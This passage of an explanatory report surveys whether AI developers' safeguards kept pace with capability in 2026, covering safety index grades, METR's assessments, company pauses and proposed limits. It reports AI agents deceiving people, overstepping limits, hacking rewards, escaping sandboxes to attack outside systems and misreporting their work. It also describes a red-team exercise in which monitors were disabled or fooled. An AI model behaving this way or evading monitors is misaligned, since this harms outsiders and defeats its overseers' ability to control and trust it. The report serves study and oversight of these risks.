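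| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

The "existential safety" category is the most relevant to whether safety effort keeps pace with capability. It covers a company's strategy for preventing AI from causing the largest-scale catastrophes, its monitoring and control of AI used internally, and its technical safety research. This was the industry's weakest category, and reviewers called existing efforts "entirely inadequate."

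Of the eight companies that appear in both editions, four got a lower overall grade and one got a higher grade. This is weak evidence of a decline in safety engineering. The institute had added two indicators since the winter, on safety incidents and military use, and either could lower a grade with no change in a company's safeguards. Some of the other indicators concern politics, such as whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence and how it lobbies on regulation.

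Mistral, which came last, objected that the framework doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is partly fair, because Mistral releases open-weight models, and a company shouldn't lose marks for failing to monitor copies it can't reach. But that lack of control is also a risk of releasing models this way, so an index that left it out would be too generous to companies that do so.

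Missing information is a more serious problem. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the institute's survey, and they also had the four lowest scores. They may do less safety work, or the reviewers may have known less about it. Answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators, so not answering can lower a company's score directly as well as by leaving reviewers with less information.

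The grades seem to reflect real differences between the companies. In FAR.AI's tests, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held up best, Google's came next and xAI's did worst, which is consistent with their order in the index. The reviewers also advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before broad internal use. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach about two weeks after the index came out.

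But OpenAI also had the best record in the index's risk assessment category because it tested broadly and worked with outside testers. Its staff saw the agents' message board in May and June and let the tests continue. A reviewer working from public documents could not have known this, so auditors need access inside the company to find that kind of failure.

### What METR found inside four companies

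In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought. The companies also provided non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, used this access to assess the danger of a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

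METR organised the evidence as a detective might, under means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what it found.

**Means** refers to what the agents could do. METR tested this with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. When results were easy to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

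**Motive** is whether agents might try. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

**Opportunity** depends on the safeguards. The companies' monitoring systems caught many cases of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. To test Anthropic's monitors, a METR researcher spent weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had been able to see the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The best models at the time had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to beat the monitors.

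METR judged that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down. This is some of the best evidence on whether safety keeps pace with capability because it directly compares what agents can do against the protections in place, instead of using spending or staffing as proxies. In early 2026, those protections were still adequate against the worst version of this risk, but METR expected that to change within months as much more robust rogue deployments became plausible.

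The Hugging Face breach two months later loosely fits the assessment, since OpenAI's agents operated without the company's knowledge but Hugging Face soon shut them out. However, the agents weren't known to be trying to stay, so the breach is a poor test of how well agents could resist a shutdown.

The four companies couldn't veto METR's report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they kept considerable influence over it. They could redact their own non-public information, and they could withdraw unannounced before approving what METR disclosed about them, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

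After the breach, METR called for outside experts to have more access than this when an agent causes a serious incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants them to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

### Two years of progress in one

How soon METR's warning comes true depends on how fast the models improve. METR studied this at Anthropic from mid-August to late October 2026, using internal data and interviews with staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR couldn't establish whether progress on messier work had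 sped up as much.

The estimate is uncertain even for well-specified tasks. Benchmark scores alone gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's overall range as 1.3 to 3. It also describes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord puts the speed-up at only about 1.4 times.

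METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If that were true and nothing else held them back, Anthropic's progress should have sped up by far more than a factor of two. Measures of input can therefore mislead about capability work too, and staff impressions are a poor substitute for measuring progress.

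Outsiders can't properly check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Benchmark scores are most of what the public can see, though Ord's critics reply that these scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

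That is a reasonable worry, and the secrecy also suits the company. METR could at least publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed important evidence. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the rest.

METR also criticised what Anthropic had told the public. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a model meets this threshold when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic's August risk report said the speed-up was less than a factor of 2. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers.

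Both statements can be true, but "less than 2" could describe a speed-up of 1.1 as well as one of 1.97, and a reader would draw very different conclusions from the two. No one can measure acceleration precisely enough for a difference of 0.03 to matter. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold.

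METR had reached a similar verdict on Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no". In both reviews, METR found the models safe enough but the published case for their safety inadequate. At least in this area, Anthropic's ability to demonstrate safety seems to have lagged further behind capability than safety itself has.

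The acceleration matters for safety engineering because some safety work takes a fixed amount of time. At the new pace, a safeguard that takes six months to build and test has to cope with what used to be a year's progress by the time it is ready. AI can speed up safety work too, so the gap doesn't have to widen. But the clearest gains are in tasks with results that are easy to grade, which doesn't include checking whether a model is honest when nobody is watching. METR measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, but nobody has published an equivalent estimate for Anthropic's safeguards.

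### Why "matching" has no agreed unit

Even complete accounts from every developer wouldn't show how much safety work is enough, because the amount needed varies so much between risks. Replit needed only ordinary engineering to separate its development and live databases, while a much larger team might fail to build a lasting safeguard into an open-weight model. The share of its budget that a company spends on safety therefore doesn't show whether it has controlled a particular risk.

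A single score can't adequately summarize different kinds of safety. Stanford HAI cites studies in which training that improved one aspect of responsible AI consistently made others worse. For example, improving safety reduced accuracy. An average can also hide the most important weakness. Anthropic's overall C+ from the Future of Life Institute combines a B+ for sharing information with a D+ for existential safety, but being open about a danger doesn't make up for failing to prevent it.

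Audits are more useful when they compare protection with capability one risk at a time and measure results instead of effort. In AISI's tests, safeguards against biological misuse came to take about 40 times longer to defeat as companies invested in them, but AISI also found that monitoring was becoming harder. Safety engineering can therefore catch up on one risk while falling behind on another, and a single ratio would hide both changes.

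METR measures the risk of rogue deployments by how large a deployment agents could start and how hard it would be for the company to stop. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If agents could by then keep a larger deployment running despite the same effort to shut it down, safeguards would have fallen behind on that risk, however much the companies had spent. Otherwise, safeguards would have kept up during a period when capability, at Anthropic at least, was growing about twice as fast as before.

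## What happened when safeguards were made a condition of going further

A developer can keep safeguards from falling behind by holding back a more capable model until the safeguards are ready. OpenAI and Anthropic both have policies that set such conditions, and in 2026 both delayed work because their protections weren't good enough. These delays are some of the best available evidence on whether stopping leads to better safeguards and what its downsides are.

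### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as being able to break into well-defended computer systems. The developer tests for that ability, and a model that has it may go further only with certain safeguards in place. Someone also has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

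Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels of ability in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could open up new routes to severe harm and could do harm before release, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards during development too.

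Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* worked in much the same way in 2025. The company could release a model if its abilities fell well short of the next threshold, or if the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do at each threshold from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit on its own to the industry-wide measures, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

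A model meets Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it leads to the doubled rate of progress described earlier, which means two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, more computing power and better algorithms each normally multiply effective scale by 3 in a year, so together they multiply it by 9. A year at double speed would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. Making researchers twice as productive doesn't count on its own, since that may not double progress.

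### Why a safety case is more than a test

A test result shows how a model behaved on one occasion. A safety case has to explain why that result, along with other facts, shows that a particular use of the model is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a safety case down into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two.

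Suppose a developer claims that agents in a training run can't reach the internet. Its evidence is that other agents spent a week trying to escape the same sandbox and failed. The developer must also show that the test agents were at least as capable as the agents in training, that nobody has changed the sandbox since, and that a monitor would catch an escape if the test had missed a flaw. A reviewer can challenge any of these claims, even if the test result is correct.

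OpenAI had tested the sandbox before its agents escaped it in July. A safety case would have required somebody to explain why thousands of agents could safely share a service with internet access. The explanation might still have been wrong, but a reviewer would have had something specific to question.

Traditional safety cases rely on a fixed design with known ways of failing. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover an AI model's abilities only after training it, and that those abilities can change with updates or new tools. A safety case for a training run is especially hard to write because the model at the end of the run will be more capable than anything the developer has been able to test.

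OpenAI acknowledged this difficulty on 29 September. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" in its guidelines. Those guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. Six weeks later, OpenAI said that every research job running agents must have an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). The company is unlikely to have reached aviation's standards in that time, so the strictness of this requirement depends on the people who approve the safety cases.

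### What the companies stopped, and why

| Company | What it stopped | Reason | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | Faulty environments were outpacing review | About a month from April |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | The Hugging Face breach and the hacking ability of a new model, Astra | Two weeks, announced in August |
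| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Still on hold in late August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | The summer's incidents | Several weeks, and longer for some |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model got onto the internet | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Cancelled |

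Only OpenAI's August decisions involved a capability threshold, and they also followed a breach. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it determined on 7 August that Astra might have Critical hacking ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* cites Axios' view that OpenAI was possibly the first leading developer to slow one of its own models over cyber risk.

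GPT-6.1 Astra was a different kind of case, since none of the framework's three areas covers honesty or obedience. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse about pushing ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so alignment can get worse from one version to the next even at a company working hard on it.

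### Whether OpenAI's protections improved

After the breach, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended monitoring to all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. Detectors first examine a model's internal activity, then pass anything suspicious to other AI models that read the monitored model's reasoning and actions. Serious alerts go to staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

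Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the July activity through the new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, but OpenAI had tuned it on the same incident.

The September incident was a better test because nobody had planned it. A network misconfiguration let a research model reach the internet during training. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, agents had been online for 11 days after the rebuild before a security alert led staff to them. Detection was far faster, at least in this one case, but containment had failed again.

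OpenAI then decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. It also had AI agents look for ways out of its systems. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat*, this work uncovered misconfigurations and previously unknown software flaws. The unknown flaws fit the search argument, but the misconfigurations are ordinary mistakes.

This experience gives some support to both sides of the argument about going slowly. The pauses gave OpenAI time to fix weaknesses, but the company says it uses teams of its strongest models to find them. A developer that had stopped at weaker models might have found fewer flaws, although its agents would also have been less dangerous. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which staff using a long-running model saw failures that the existing tests had missed. The company therefore paused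 access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so. Each job has to check with Control Room before a model can generate anything, and if Control Room fails, the models stop. Raj reports that OpenAI built the control into the shared software that runs its models because researchers' own programs change too often to hold it reliably.

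Those 35 seconds are a small part of the possible delay. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its system flagging a problem, and the staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps took the full time, an agent could keep working for about an hour. Even with that delay, staff could have interrupted the attack on Hugging Face, but perhaps not a faster one. Stopping the model also doesn't stop a program it has already left running on somebody else's computer.

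### What the delays cost

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November and roughly tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at the top of Epoch AI's index of general capability. OpenAI remained among the leaders after stopping some training twice, cancelling a release and tightening its requirements. This is evidence against the fear that even a short delay would leave a company unable to compete.

The tie is much weaker evidence that the delays did little to slow OpenAI's progress. Nobody knows how capable its models would have been by November without them. The tie also shows only OpenAI's position relative to Anthropic, which had slowed some of its own training, so both companies may have been less advanced than they would otherwise have been.

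The pauses may not have affected GPT-6.2 Astra much. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models whose training it stopped in September, and that it hoped to build later GPT-6 models on the same base. If GPT-6.2 Astra came from that base, the September pause mainly affected other research, and any loss might not appear until a later generation. The tie also doesn't show what OpenAI gave up by delaying its largest training run.

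OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. With a fixed supply of computing power, a company could do 100/120 as much work if all of it were monitored this way, or about a sixth less. OpenAI also wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research, but didn't give a figure in money.

Isolating models from the internet may have been less of a burden than some people expected. OpenAI gave its models a large indexed collection of saved web pages to use instead of the live internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would effectively mean moving research teams into them. He also doubted that the benefits would justify the burden for a company that acted alone. Using saved pages and blocking connections at the edge of the network is less disruptive than what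 he described, though it may teach models less about using live websites. Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI was not alone in taking on this burden.

Epoch's index doesn't measure safety, so the tie can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is more honest than the model OpenAI shelved. Whether the delays succeeded depends on that comparison at least as much as on the company's ranking.

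### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic had begun to slow some work before the summer's incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company was producing training environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn, faster than it could check them. Some rewarded cheating, and others were impossible to solve honestly. In February the company threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, and it flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments in use.

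A controlled comparison suggests that this work mattered. In simulations, the "Hacker Opus" described earlier, trained on 80 flawed environments, broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The same model misbehaved less before this training, so the flawed environments probably caused much of the difference. The result doesn't show that ordinary training, with far fewer flawed environments, has the same effect.

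Security had also fallen behind. Anthropic says it determined in April that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses", which is close to a developer saying that capability outruns containment. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

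Anthropic admits that this large hardening effort overlooked evaluations, where the incidents happened, especially those run by outside companies. It had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the correct configuration of the test environments.

The remedies add further safeguards. A classifier, a model trained to recognise a particular kind of behaviour, now monitors Anthropic's own hacking tests and blocks escape attempts before they run. Outside testers must by default seal the sandbox from the internet, check it before every evaluation, and have the model look for weaknesses under close supervision. They should also confirm that each task can be solved, and write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"). If somebody has left a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the statement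 is false and gives the model a reason to doubt that what it sees is real.

In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its own higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The two pauses differed in scope, but Anthropic had drawn too flattering a contrast between itself and OpenAI.

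### Anthropic crosses its own threshold

In August, Anthropic said it had not yet met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration, though SiliconANGLE quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) explains that models scored too high on the company's best task-based tests for those tests to reveal further gains. This makes the threshold hard to apply as models approach it.

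On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for a share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) says the sale would raise up to $64.4 billion for the company and its selling shareholders.

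Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Under its policy, the company plans to:

- pursue ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems
- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by studying their internal activity
- make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find flaws
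- publish its findings and have at least one disinterested outside expert review them.

Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April. The outside review is probably the most useful item, because METR's earlier reviews found weaknesses in the company's published reasoning that readers could not have found themselves.

The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. Under them, a developer would need to make a strong argument that no one could use its models to cause a catastrophe, including a team backed by a leading state or the developer's own chief executive. It would also need to argue that the models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic aims to promote these standards but has not committed to meeting them alone.

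Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the day before the filing. A company can announce that it has crossed a threshold and release a model it rates as low-risk without contradicting itself, especially when the announcement concerns future models. But crossing the threshold was a reason to take more precautions and report more, not to stop development.

### Which outside pressures bind

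| Measure | Is it binding? | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and comply with it |
| The EU's AI Act | Yes | Assess and reduce systemic risks from the most capable general-purpose models |
| State lawsuits against OpenAI | Only through a court order or settlement | Depends on the outcome |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No, it is a proposal | Nothing unless lawmakers pass it |
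| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | No | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to TensorFeed, its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law gives a company's published framework legal force but lets the company write most of it.

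The laws may also cover unreleased models less fully than released ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with both laws, applies its systemic risk processes to released models, but to internal ones only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight. The limited coverage of internal models matters a great deal because an internal research model drove most of the attack on Hugging Face.

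California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Florida had already asked a court for an emergency order halting ChatGPT's development until third parties approved its guardrails. If either state wins, a judge could impose conditions that OpenAI didn't write. Until then, the suits mainly give developers a financial reason to be careful.

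Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call on 9 November. It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

### Developers as judges of their own conditions

Critics object that companies change conditions that become inconvenient. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its next level of safeguards before it reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 without having fully defined that next level. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy, and later said that it had defined the next thresholds. Obsolete answered that the original promise also covered early-warning tests.

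Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy renewed the complaint. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled Anthropic employees telling him that the old policy was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that OpenAI may also relax its conditions if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though the company promised to remain more protective than that rival.

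Changing a policy doesn't always weaken it. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the April revisions clarified the acceleration threshold and gave the trust that elects most of its board the power to approve outside reviewers. A policy that never changed would still contain tests that models had long since saturated. But until a company's promise becomes hard to keep, readers can't tell which parts of it will survive.

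Companies also judge whether they have met their conditions. Platformer reported in July that safety experts thought the Hugging Face breach showed OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI did not announce until August that Astra might have reached that level. Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that a classifier guarding against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for 11 months before the company noticed. During those months, its own checks had wrongly suggested that the safeguard was working as intended.

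The companies can reply that their conditions did delay products and research. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the most visible example, but a company might have done the same for commercial reasons. Sam Altman described the decision as a normal part of business, and customers do notice when an agent misreports its work or acts without permission. The September pause is better evidence that OpenAI will delay its own work for safety, because the company stopped work on its most capable models over an incident with no reported harm to customers.

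By September, however, OpenAI had suffered a notorious breach and was facing legal action, so outside pressure may explain its willingness to stop as much as its written conditions do. Mowshowitz would like more people to have the power to stop a training run, including board members and technical staff. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist give the approvals, and all three work for the company that wants the model.

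## Arguments over whether safety work must come before highly autonomous AI

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work in 2026, but neither gave up building more autonomous agents. Some researchers think nobody should build highly autonomous AI, meaning agents that pursue long tasks across many systems without people approving the steps, until adequate safeguards exist. Their argument has three parts:

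1. Highly autonomous AI could cause harm that nobody can undo.
2. Developers can't rely on adding adequate safeguards afterwards.
3. Adequate safeguards must therefore exist first.

### Where the argument could fail

The claim about irreversible harm is a prediction, so past incidents can only partly test it. The record so far is fairly mild. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophes among their 698 incidents, and Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents within days. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites the same breach in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could hijack computers across the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

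That is one executive's worry, not a measurement, though METR had also expected much more robust rogue deployments to become plausible within months. Even damage on that scale might be repairable at great expense, but deaths and a permanent loss of control over an AI system could not be undone. The prediction would be wrong if people never gave agents enough access to do such things, or could always shut the agents down in time.

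Developers have often added safeguards later with some success. Replit separated its databases after its agent deleted one, and OpenAI took days to notice the July escape but noticed the September one within 15 minutes. In both cases, the company still controlled the system after it failed and could change it. A developer loses that control when it releases a model's weights, and would also lose it if agents kept themselves running despite attempts to stop them. So the case against adding safeguards later is strong mainly where developers might be unable to fix the system after its first serious failure.

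Even if both premises are true, the conclusion depends on three further assumptions: that someone can define "adequate", that researchers can develop the safeguards before they have the system, and that waiting prevents more harm than it causes. Most of the disagreement is about these assumptions.

### Not building it at all

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) takes one of the strictest positions. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the following year. The paper ranks AI systems by how much control people hand over to them. At the lowest level, a program prints a model's answer. At higher levels, the model decides which branch of the program to run, then which tools to use, then whether to keep working. At the highest level, the model writes new code and runs it.

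Mitchell and colleagues considered how ceding control to AI agents affects values such as accuracy, efficiency and consistency. Some effects are mixed. For example, an agent that needs less guidance is more helpful, but it may also replace somebody's job. Errors get worse, because a mistake in one step carries over into the next. They concluded that risks to people rise with autonomy and recommended semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

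This classification is based on reasoning, not measurement, so it can't show how steeply risk rises or how much of the rise a good sandbox would cancel. Mitchell and her co-authors define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". This definition is hard to apply because whether an ordinary coding agent meets it depends on the agent's containment. OpenAI's agents went beyond their constraints on 8 July, though nobody at the company had decided to build a fully autonomous system. In practice, a developer could comply with a ban on such systems only if its containment worked.

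The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, covers a later stage, AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. It calls for a prohibition on developing such AI until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed it.

This puts the burden of proof on developers, but it would do little about systems like those of 2026, which attacked outsiders despite being well short of superintelligence. It also requires somebody to recognise when a company is getting close to superintelligence. Anthropic's best task-based tests for its own research threshold stopped being informative just as its models approached that threshold.

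Bengio would avoid the danger by building a different kind of system. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues described a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. One part would propose theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system could help human scientists or serve as a guardrail for an agent, estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

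Such a guardrail would need a very low risk limit, because small risks add up when an agent takes millions of actions. It would also have to interpret the agent's actions correctly, and AISI has found that monitors are weak at this when they are less capable than the model they monitor. People could also turn a question-answering system back into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out its answers. Many customers would want that, so the proposal probably needs rules about use as well as a new design.

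### Slowing down without stopping

A more moderate group wants to keep building, but at a speed that safeguards can match. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports on a July statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its signatories, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks this distinction and the choice of "pacing" over "pause" were key to how the letter was written.

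In September, Amodei asked for a slowdown. His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with employee-level access, because otherwise nobody could confirm that the company had slowed down. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also outlined legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development. He still considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable.

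In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, Altman and Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. They reason that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved or as people themselves became more capable.

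This applies the safety-first argument one step at a time, so nobody has to design safeguards for a system they haven't seen. It leaves the hardest decisions open, such as how large a step should be and who judges the evidence. Altman and Brockman want the first test to be whether people can still monitor the models, but concede that applying any standard will take some judgement.

Governments might not leave those decisions to the companies. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations from the state's governor that would let California order a model shut down in an emergency and cap the computing power a company devotes to AI research run by AI. None of this was law when he wrote, and the legislature was due to return on 7 December.

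### What a limit would measure

OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before it goes through reinforcement learning. Suppose a model reads n tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives the token that actually comes next a probability of p₁ the first time, p₂ the second, and so on. Its log-perplexity is then:

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

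In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki compares models by their log loss, a measure of prediction error, on a set of OpenAI's own code. Lower is better: a perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69. He puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at 0.91. Groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI better, for instance with a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors.

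There may not be much time for safety work. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and about five months at the recent one.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's. But Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure doesn't capture anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. The Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家) gives the figures he used to illustrate the problem. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index.

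| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
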